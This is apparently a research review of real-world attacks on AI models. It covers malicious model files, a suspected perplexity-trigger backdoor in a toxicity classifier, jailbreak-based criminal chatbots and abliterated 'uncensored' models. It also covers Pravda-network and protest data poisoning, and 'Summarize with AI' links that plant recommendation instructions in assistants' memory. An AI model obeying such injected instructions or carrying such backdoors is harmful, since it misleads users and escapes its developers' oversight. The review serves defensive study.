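The other four include "tabular-playground", "test-model" and "hazard". The first runs the system command "touch", which normally creates an empty file. This is harmless, and is how a tester would check that code can run.

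Calling these files "real-world malware" is a judgement, because Ali and Case don't identify the people behind any of the four. Two of them may have been tests. An account called LQCTestingSpace uploaded the fake Qwen2 model, and the fake LoRA file had "test" in its name. Both contacted outside servers, and the LoRA file sent real data to them, which goes further than most demonstrations need to, though a careless tester might do the same. The first question for a real-world case is whether there was a real adversary, and here the answer is only probable.

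If all four were attacks, the rates are about 2 per 100,000 models in the first scan and 1 per 100,000 in the longer run. The longer run covered 224,164 models and found 105 malicious ones. Both rates are likely to be underestimates. ModelShield runs on Linux and would miss a payload written for Windows. Ali and Case also ran four older scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and checked every alarm by hand. They confirmed eight malicious files, of which ModelShield had caught only five.

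That check also shows why alarm counts are misleading. The older scanners flagged 565 models in the subset, and 557 of these alarms were false. Similarly, in 2024 Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses in model files of a Python function that Hugging Face labels unsafe, but found no malicious uses among them.

The same breakdown isn't possible for the other two scans. Zhao and colleagues classified their malicious finds, which included proofs of concept as well as remote control and theft. Digregorio and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 23 of their files behaved maliciously, with payloads ranging from running system commands to opening reverse shells. They did not sort the files by purpose, and a researcher's demonstration can also open a reverse shell.

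Some of the 91 models from 2024 are probably harmless, though the evidence is indirect. Researchers who build scanners share a test set of 84 supposedly malicious models, several of them from repositories that also went into the MalHug collection. Digregorio and colleagues examined 80 of the 84 and concluded that 21 could not harm a computer. Eighteen of those did little more than print a message, another failed with an error before it reached its payload, and another tried to run a script that wasn't there. Ali and Case found much the same, including files that wrote harmless text files with names like "YOUAREHACKED.txt". The test set doesn't show how many of the 91 models are harmless.

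The prevalence of tests also affects how to interpret claims about scanners. The four older tools detected between 29% and 93% of the 41 models that ModelShield found. These tools mostly look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and many of the 41 files appear to use functions that their uploaders chose because such a list omitted them. The figures therefore measure how well the tools detect files designed to evade them, and probably understate how well they detect less careful malware. ModelShield scores 100% by definition, because the 41 models are the ones it found.

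Few uploaders of malicious models seem to have tried hard to avoid detection. Zhao and colleagues had seen no disguised code in models as of 2024. Digregorio and colleagues knew of no uploaded model that checked whether it was being monitored, a common technique in ordinary malware.

None of the three scans could have found a learned backdoor, because none examines what a model has learned. RE-MOAT and ModelShield record what a model does to the computer, and MalHug examines the program code in a file. Digregorio and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoning from the attacks they try to detect.

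### The toxicity classifier that CLIBE flagged

One study, *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), searched popular models for learned backdoors and found one suspected case. It focused on backdoors whose triggers have no fixed wording, such as a writing style, a rare sentence structure, or a passage written by a language model. These triggers are much harder to find than a single odd word, which a defender can try to work out.

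The last of these, the perplexity trigger, is named after a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. To use it, an attacker has a language model continue an ordinary comment, then submits the comment with its continuation, so the wording is different every time. During training, the attacker gives such texts the label they want, and the classifier learns to associate machine-written continuations with it.

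CLIBE tries to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. The idea is that the backdoor depends on a group of neurons that stay quiet on normal text, and that a small change to the weights can wake them. For a classifier that sorts comments into "toxic" and "harmless", the method works roughly as follows:

1. Collect texts that the model confidently puts in one class, say "toxic".
2. Take a few of them and adjust the weights in one layer, just enough for the model to call those few "harmless".
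3. Give the altered model the rest of the texts and measure how far each one has moved towards "harmless".
4. Repeat in the other direction.

In a clean model, the adjustment should work on the few texts used to make it and have a weak, uneven effect on others. If the model has a backdoor, the adjustment will probably activate it, moving nearly all the other texts towards the same label by similar amounts. CLIBE measures how spread out the results are using entropy, which is lower when they are more alike, and treats a value below a set threshold as a sign of a backdoor.

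CLIBE had an average F1 score above 0.90 on models whose history the researchers knew. F1 combines the share of backdoored models that a test catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then ran CLIBE on 49 text models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and it flagged three.

In Zeng and colleagues' tests, CLIBE wrongly flagged between zero and about 7.5% of clean models, depending on the task. At the highest rate, it would flag three or four of 49 clean models, so three alarms are not surprising in themselves. The researchers therefore tried all three kinds of trigger on the flagged models. Two of the models, with entropy values around 1.9, made few mistakes, which largely clears them, although a backdoor with some other trigger could have passed the same tests.

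The third model had a much lower value, 1.1, and misclassified 96% of the test samples with a perplexity trigger. It was a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, as of April 2024. Zeng and colleagues wrote that they "hypothesize that this model contains a perplexity backdoor". They reported it to Hugging Face, which suggested that they discuss the model on its forum.

The evidence for a planted backdoor goes beyond a single strange test result. Zeng and colleagues had trained their own toxicity classifiers with perplexity backdoors, and the trigger worked 85% to 97% of the time, depending on how much of the training data they had poisoned. The suspect model's 96% is in that range. CLIBE also produced no false alarms in that experiment, which used the same type of model as the suspect for the same task. The entropy value and the error rate come from different tests, and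 the entropy test used no triggers.

A planted backdoor would also make sense for an attacker. Someone who wanted to get abusive comments past a moderation system could have a language model add a sentence or two to each one.

But a classifier without a backdoor could also fail in this way. Suppose it learned from short comments, most of which were toxic because of a single insult. A machine-written continuation makes the comment longer, so the insult becomes a smaller part of it, and the toxicity score might fall below the cut-off. This wouldn't explain every error, because the continuation repeats the insult in at least one of the examples Zeng and colleagues print.

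Comparing the suspected model with other toxicity classifiers on the same texts would help. The two other flagged models made few mistakes, but that comparison is weak if their makers trained them for different tasks. Adding human-written continuations of the same length would make the test better still. A perplexity backdoor should respond mainly to the machine-written continuations, while a classifier that performs poorly on longer comments should fail on both.

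Even a clear result from that test would not show that anybody had planted the behaviour. A developer who was short of harmless comments might have used a language model to write more, and the classifier could then have learned that machine-written text is harmless. A model that an attacker had deliberately taught the same association could look the same from the outside. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the training data or a credible account from the person who trained the model.

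The suspected backdoor is therefore a good candidate for a real attack, but it is unconfirmed. Zeng and colleagues measured an effect but did not identify an adversary or show how the behaviour got into the weights. These four studies report no other suspected learned backdoor from a public hub, and this one came from a sample of 49 models at a time when Hugging Face had more than 800,000.

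## Fine-tuned and altered models in criminal and public use, 2023 to 2026

Most people who alter language models want to use the altered model themselves or share it with others who want the same thing, and many put "uncensored" in its name. A planted backdoor, by contrast, works only if someone else runs the model without knowing the backdoor is there. If an openly altered model does harm, the victim is usually a third party, such as someone who receives a phishing email written with it.

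Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for malware, weapons instructions and the like, and people who alter the models usually aim to remove those refusals. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, and anyone who can download the weights can change them.

### What the sellers of criminal chatbots had

According to Simonovich's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025), a chatbot called WormGPT appeared on the underground site Hack Forums in June 2023. Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend* described it as a custom-trained version of GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, sold for 60 euros a month. The developer told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid and the model had become "5 or 6 times better" since its release. Nobody outside the project appears to have confirmed any custom training.

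*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) investigated 14 services of this kind. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never got access to them. Other forum users reported the same experience with WormGPT and called FraudGPT a scam. The researchers also found 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. That is fewer than the 200 customers the developer claimed, but some may have paid earlier or by another route.

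The researchers obtained nine of the other services. They read the source code where the seller supplied it, and monitored the network traffic of services that ran on websites. EscapeGPT's traffic, for instance, contained the settings "model=gpt-3.5-turbo" and "jailbreak=gpt-evil". A jailbreak is a set of instructions that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. The evidence was inconclusive for three services, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise which of six candidate models had written a given answer. It could only choose among those six, but its choices agreed with the other evidence.

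| Service | Underlying model | Did the seller fine-tune it? |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J, by the seller's account | Advertised, not verified |
| FraudGPT, 2023 | Unknown | Not verified; paying customers reported a scam |
| BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT, 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | No sign of it |
| WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, 2023 | OpenAI's older Davinci models | No sign of it |
| CodeGPT and MakerGPT, 2023 | Not named; both relied on jailbreak instructions | No sign of it |
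| FreedomGPT, 2023 | A public, uncensored version of Llama 2 | No sign of it; someone else had altered the model |
| xzin0vich-WormGPT, 2024 | Mixtral | Not established |
| keanu-WormGPT, 2025 | Grok | Not established |

WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working after OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models in January 2024, which is strong evidence that their sellers had no models of their own. Only FreedomGPT ran on altered weights, and its code pointed to a file that anyone could download from Hugging Face. Of 198 free criminal chatbots that the researchers found on two public hosting sites, 196 also used commercial models, from OpenAI or Anthropic.

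The two later services in the table reused the name WormGPT. Simonovich, who works at the security company Cato Networks, called it "a recognizable brand" for uncensored models in TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*. Both services ran through chatbots on the messaging service Telegram, according to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*. Simonovich traced one to Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other to Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. This doesn't establish whether the sellers trained the models further. CyberScoop reports that sellers usually assemble such products from open models and other existing tools.

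Writers have nevertheless repeated the advertised claim that WormGPT was fine-tuned. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), a survey, lists it under models "specifically designed or fine-tuned for malicious purposes". Even Lin and colleagues call WormGPT fine-tuned when they compare prices, although they never received a copy. The security company Sophos, however, found users on four criminal forums and marketplaces alleging that some WormGPT-style tools were scams.

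WormGPT's developer may not have needed to fine-tune GPT-J, and could have put it behind a web page unaltered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, counts GPT-J itself among the uncensored models because it has no proper safeguards.

The services that worked produced harmful material of mixed quality. About two thirds of EscapeGPT's answers to requests for malicious code compiled, and no scanner on VirusTotal flagged the results. But when the 2024 team asked all nine services for programs that exploit two particular software flaws, 22 of the 50 programs they got compiled and none succeeded. People also recognised the services' phishing emails more often than older, human-written ones (78% against 69%).

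The team then searched for the services' output in real attacks. VirusTotal had no earlier record of the malware they had produced, and none of 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages closely resembled what they had written. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time and the team could compare only the texts it had generated.

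### Fine-tuning: the hobbyists came first

The academic demonstration people usually cite is *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, October 2023), whose title states its finding. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two similar experiments. In one, fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 hand-picked examples for about an hour on a consumer graphics card made it comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had previously refused. In the other, a team removed most of the safeguards from a much larger model for less than $200.

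Hobbyists were already making uncensored models. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of new ones on Hugging Face began to climb in April 2023, six months before the paper by Qi and colleagues. Some hobbyists trained their models on openly harmful text, and others used ordinary conversations with the refusals deleted.

The April date is somewhat uncertain because the count includes models that never had safeguards. FreedomGPT is better evidence. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and sample collection for the 2024 study had ended by October. In those three months, one person had made an uncensored version and another had built a paid service on it. They are very unlikely to have learned the idea from a paper published in October.

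The research that helped hobbyists was mostly about how to train models cheaply. Of the 562 uncensored models whose makers described their training method, 358 used LoRA, a general-purpose method published in 2021.

### Editing out refusals: the paper came first

The second technique, which hobbyists call "abliteration", has a clearer origin. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with thousands of dimensions. In June 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that refusal depends on a single direction in this space. Editing the weights so that the model can't represent that direction removes most of its ability to refuse, without further training.

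The follow-up study identified 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. The makers of 180 of them said which program they had used, naming six public scripts in total. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, the method took some skill until November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic reduced the work to a single command.

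No models made with Heretic appeared in October 2025, but 132 appeared in November, more than half of that month's new uncensored models. Excluding repackaged copies, makers published about 89 uncensored models a month before the tool came out and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. Heretic accounts for a little over half of the later figure, so the number of models made with other methods, or with no method named, seems to have risen too, to around 155 a month.

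NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

Abliteration makes models much more likely to answer harmful requests, though they still refuse some. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to a sample of abliterated models and to the models they came from. The originals answered 12.5% of the time and the abliterated models 68%. For fine-tuned models, the rate rose from about 21% to 78%. These rates count any answer without a stock refusal phrase, so they include some useless answers. But two other language models also scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average rose from about 1.5 for the originals to above 4 for the abliterated models.

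The route from research to use is much better documented for altered models than for spam filters or antivirus databases. The weights changed, researchers measured the effect, and the method follows directly from a published finding. In most cases, however, there was no attack, because someone who edits their own copy of a model has not touched anybody else's system. Whether they are an adversary depends on what they do with the edited model.

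### How many altered models there are

The published totals are larger than the number of distinct altered models. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models in 2025, but about three quarters of these are copies compressed to run on an ordinary computer.

The study's download figures need even more care, because seven of the ten most downloaded "uncensored" models are original releases. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which Mistral AI itself released without safeguards. The seven original releases account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, and those downloads don't measure demand for altered models.

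Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories with 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025. For comparison, one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads. His search terms included "uncensored" and "jailbreak", but also "roleplay", which would catch some models whose makers never tried to remove refusals. Downloads also overstate the number of users, since a person who runs a model on a new machine downloads it again.

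He also tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe prompts. They complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified models. The exact 80.0% figure is less certain than the gap between the two groups, because 10a Labs quotes 74.1% from an earlier version of the article. The journal also published a two-page notice about it in January 2026, according to the record for Sokhansanj (2026).

10a Labs' count is the most useful of the three because it separates originals from copies. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models from January 2024 to March 2026, and 8,164 compressed versions. It used GPT-5, a language model, to sort the repositories, and no human checked a sample to see how often the model was wrong.

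Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions. One of these accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but this probably made little difference to anyone who wanted the models, because other people had copied them. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models in their study had spread to five other hosting sites.

### What people do with them

Nobody can observe most of this use, because the models run on people's own computers. Researchers have instead studied applications built on these models, but disagree about how many are malicious.

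10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The largest group was general chatbots, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs, at 16% each. Only nine repositories were dedicated malware generators. Lin and colleagues had two people review 229 applications in 2025. They judged most benign and 14 (6%) malicious. Of the malicious applications, 11 were for role-play and three for storytelling, with sexual or otherwise offensive content. One of them, HitlerGPT, imitates the way Hitler spoke.

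Part of the difference must come from the definitions, and neither percentage is a crime rate. 10a Labs includes any application that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, along with tools for fraud and hacking. Lin and colleagues count erotic fiction as a malicious service, although much of it is lawful.

Commercial websites use uncensored models mainly for adult role-play. Of 52 such sites in the 2025 study, 37 offered it, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some companies sell uncensored models openly. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a well-known maker to produce an uncensored version of a Mistral model and advertises how rarely it refuses.

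People have other lawful reasons to want such a model. Security researchers need to discuss attacks, and an ordinary chatbot may refuse to help them. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police could use altered models to simulate possible attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, regards a model as a tool like a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what it may answer.

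There is less evidence of criminal use. The 2025 study searched three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models. Most advertised services. In the rest, experienced users explained how to run such a model at home instead of paying for something like WormGPT. NPR reports that a user on one cybercrime forum asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack.

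One criminal recommended Heretic to another less than two years after the finding behind it was published. The recommendation doesn't show that the scam calls took place, or that the person asking needed more than a jailbreak, which was enough for several of the sellers in 2023.

The supply of altered models also probably does not limit their use. New applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links it to Ollama, a program that lets people install models from its own library with a single command.

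### Child sexual abuse material and image models

Muah.AI, a commercial erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users, ran on renamed versions of two public uncensored models from the Dolphin family. Lin and colleagues cite reports that it offered role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The site had rules against such prompts and began to remove them, but some creators reworded them to get around the rules. Here the altered weights probably did matter, since a model with its refusals intact would be more likely to decline them.

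None of the counts above includes altered image generators, and Sokhansanj left them out deliberately. Image generators tend to be far smaller than language models, so people run them at home and remove their safeguards much more often, and this use is harder to track. He notes that people routinely use them to make fraudulent deepfakes and pornographic images. An estimate based only on language models therefore omits what may be the larger part of the abuse.

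An abusive image alone does not prove that the offender used an altered model. NPR reports that people have also generated deepfake child sexual abuse material using popular chatbots with their safeguards in place. To establish that an offender fine-tuned a model, or used one that someone else had fine-tuned, investigators would need the model file or another record of how the offender made the image.

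## Planted text, protest poisoning and insider sabotage, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot that a company runs on its own computers is harder for outsiders to change than a model they can download and edit. They usually try by publishing text where the chatbot or its developer might pick it up. Propagandists, marketers and opponents of AI have all done this in the past few years, and news reports tend to call all of it poisoning.

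Published text may enter the training data and change the model's weights, or it may only affect what the chatbot finds in a web search. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a company can stop its chatbot from retrieving a site by blocking the domain, but the only way to get the site's content out of the weights is to retrain the model at great expense. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

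### Telling training from retrieval

How quickly chatbots repeat planted text is a good clue to how they got it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the tech reporters who are best at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and other chatbots were repeating the claim. No company could have collected the page, trained a model on it and released that model within a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching. This was therefore retrieval manipulation, although Schneier's title calls it training-data poisoning.

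Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group, post absurd false news in the hope of corrupting the training of AI models. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* put the group's membership at 45,000. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature told users that Trump had died of rabies on the 7th of that month. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), calls this data poisoning, but the false claim appears to have come from web search rather than a model's training. The answer cited two websites as its sources, according to a press report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), and the supposed death was less than three weeks old.

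When the planted text is older, speed no longer helps. A tester can instead ask the same question with web search on and with it off, several times each because chatbots vary their answers. If the false claim appears only with search on, the chatbot is finding it on the web. If it also appears with search off, it is probably in the model's weights, but it may have come from somewhere other than the planted pages. To check, the tester needs a model whose training data ends before the pages went online. If that model makes the same claim with search off, the pages can't be the cause.

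### Who the Pravda network writes for

The Pravda network, the Russian-linked sites in Hershkovitz's list of "real-world" cases, is the largest known campaign of this kind. It went online in April 2022. By March 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, counted an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours and estimated the total at 3.6 million a year. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

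Few people read these sites. One of the English-language ones had about 955 visitors a month, while the site of the Russian state broadcaster RT had an estimated 14.4 million. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network's text was meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. Its staff hedged this claim in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, writing of a "potential intent".

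Other evidence of intent is also indirect. The English-language site gives crawlers a complete directory of its pages, which makes the site easy to copy, but sites that want to rank well in ordinary search engines do this too. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network spreads some of his stories, but NewsGuard doesn't identify him as one of its operators. The network's many unread pages could also be the work of a contractor paid by the article.

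### Two audits of the same propaganda

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of their responses, debunked it in nearly half, and gave no real answer in the rest.

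Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a far lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, entering the same 13 prompts four times per chatbot in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five concerned details that hardly anyone except the Pravda sites had written about.

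| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda page | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two audits' results are much closer on links than on repetition of claims, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how the testers asked and what they counted. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or came from a hostile user. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, which makes it impossible to work out how much each difference contributed.

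Every prompt in both audits was about a claim from Russian disinformation, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users come across this material. NewsGuard also writes that the network's 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", but the chatbots in its audit cited 92 of them.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to a Pravda page. Links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's prompts and in 20 of the 160 answers about obscure details. The researchers argue that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because little else was available.

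This is a good argument against the claim that the network has changed what chatbots answer about Russia in general. It is weaker against the claim of deliberate manipulation, because planted pages would have the most effect where they have little competition. In *Talking points*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics, whereas this one translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish.

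The Institute for Strategic Dialogue ran its own test, putting 300 queries in five languages to chatbots. Of the answers, 18% contained content attributed to the Russian state, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek*, an article on the findings. This figure isn't comparable to the 8% for Pravda because it covers Russian state sources in general, including official outlets like RT.

None of these figures shows an effect on any model's weights. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", but the news site Meduza changed this to "training data" in its headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Some of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly come from retrieval. One chatbot, asked whether Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump, cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, only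 two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit.

Alyukov and colleagues didn't separate the routes either. They let each chatbot decide whether to search the web because most people use chatbots that way, as they explain in *Appendix G* (2025). Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, but nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so at least 17 of the 21 false answers had no supporting Pravda link. Those 17 could have come from the models' weights, other websites or guesswork. Running the same prompts with search switched off would have narrowed down the possibilities.

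### From a web archive to a model's weights

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes four stages that planted text must pass through to change a model: someone places it on web pages, a crawler copies it, it survives the developer's filters, and it resurfaces when somebody uses the trained model. Earlier researchers had paid little attention to the filters, which may remove the text before any model trains on it.

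DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found that it contained 37 articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 English-language ones a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, which has roughly two billion items, they would make up about 0.002% of it. DFRLab expects that they will "almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy. That might happen on topics that few others write about, but it is a forecast. DFRLab also says that training data "has already been compromised", a claim that needs evidence from stages after crawling.

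DFRLab looked for such evidence using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model not trained as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The test involves no web search, so a long word-for-word match must come from the model's weights. The model reproduced almost exactly an RT article from January 2023 about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. DFRLab couldn't use the model to test for Pravda articles, because its training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles are newer.

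Luck played a large part in the results of two other campaigns. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its articles. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after the browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so the pages DFRLab checked were archived without their text. The firms' press releases didn't need a script to display their text, and the model reproduced one about a Chinese state documentary almost verbatim.

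The RT result proves that Russian propaganda can get into a model's weights, but not that anyone poisoned the model. RT publishes for human readers, and nobody has shown that it wrote the article for crawlers. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily assert the article's claims when a user asks about them.

Even if a chatbot did learn a Kremlin claim in training, the claim would be hard to trace to the Pravda network, because the network copies its stories from elsewhere. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training language models. The articles come from many governments, not just Russia's, but the number gives an idea of how much state-controlled news developers collect without anyone planting it.

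At least one developer has removed the Pravda network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers dropped every domain under EU sanctions, including Pravda's. They also filtered other Russian-language text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses dissenting views on subjects such as the war. NewsGuard doubts that blocking domains will be enough, because the network keeps adding new ones and the original sources remain online.

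There is still no public evidence that the network's pages have changed any model's weights.

### Instructions in a chatbot's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were planting text in AI assistants to promote themselves, a practice it called "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The method, described in Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, uses the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites, which are links that open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in.

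Suppose an investment firm's blog has a button that asks a visitor's AI assistant to summarise the article. The button's link also contains an instruction to remember the firm as a trusted source. An assistant that stores facts about its user may save this instruction, and may then recommend the firm when the visitor asks weeks later where to invest. Clicking the button doesn't change the model's weights, and it affects only the assistants of users who click it.

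Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, according to the security company Aviatrix. These companies were clearly real adversaries, since they targeted assistants in everyday use for their own profit. The figures count only attempts and don't show how many assistants saved the instruction, or how often one then recommended a company it would otherwise have left out.

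A user who finds the saved instruction can delete it, so the technique's effect on an assistant's recommendations is not necessarily permanent, although the technology site The Decoder called it permanent in *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*.

### Altered pictures and traps for crawlers

Some people poison data to protest AI companies' use of their work. The best-known tool for this is Nightshade, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago that artists run on their pictures before posting them online.

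An image generator trains on captioned pictures. Software converts each picture into a list of numbers representing its content, and the generator learns which numbers go with which words. Nightshade slightly changes the pixels of a picture of, say, a dog so that its numbers resemble those of a cat picture. A person still sees a dog that matches the caption "dog", so checking captions against pictures won't reveal the change. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures may start to draw cats when a user asks for dogs. Because the captions stay correct, the method belongs with the attacks in MITRE's catalogue that leave labels unchanged.

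Nightshade's makers showed this effect in the laboratory by putting the altered pictures into the training data themselves. There is no public evidence that the program has damaged an image generator in commercial use. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures went online, whether a developer collected them, or whether the changes survived resizing and compression. Many artists may be satisfied if fear of poisoning leads developers to leave their pictures out of training data, even if no model is harmed.

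Website owners can use Nepenthes to trap crawlers that ignore a site's robots.txt, the file that asks automated visitors to keep out of certain pages. It sends a crawler into an endless maze of pages that link only to one another. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, the tool's creator, known only as Aaron, began planning an attack on such crawlers after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site.

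The trap can also feed the crawler "Markov babble", which a program generates by picking each word according to which words tend to follow the previous ones in some sample text. It looks like language for a few words at a time but makes no sense over a paragraph. Developers already filter out a lot of meaningless text, so the babble may never reach a model. The maze is more certain to do damage, because it wastes the crawler's time even if nobody trains on what it collects.

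### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a more ambitious version of the same protest, began in January 2026. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to poisoned training data. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* relied on an informant who works for a major American technology company involved in AI. Futurism repeats the informant's claim that the project's members also work for such companies.

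The organisers' documents look like normal code and prose rather than babble, but they contain mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a hand audit of 322 of them, drawn at random from 1,971. Of the 164 code documents, 57% had broken logic and 58% misused a real programming interface. Of the 158 text documents, 63% had broken logic and 42% stated an invented fact. In one example, the code would run but had two branches swapped, and the prose named a team that doesn't exist.

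The researchers also asked six language models to find the defects using the same four criteria. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92, while the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. A developer who relies on a language model to filter out bad documents could therefore miss many of the defective ones. But a filter can also block the addresses that serve these documents, which doesn't require finding the defect in each one.

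The clearest sign of uptake is *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for a popular type of web forum. It puts hidden links to the poisoned text on every page that logged-out visitors see. By default, it also uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to follow those links, so only crawlers that ignore robots.txt collect the text. This protects search engines and other compliant crawlers, but it also lets developers avoid the poison by complying. The plugin's page includes no test of its claim that training on the text makes a model worse.

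The Register reported that Poison Fountain "was inspired by" a data poisoning paper that Anthropic had published the previous October. In that paper, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a learned backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size.

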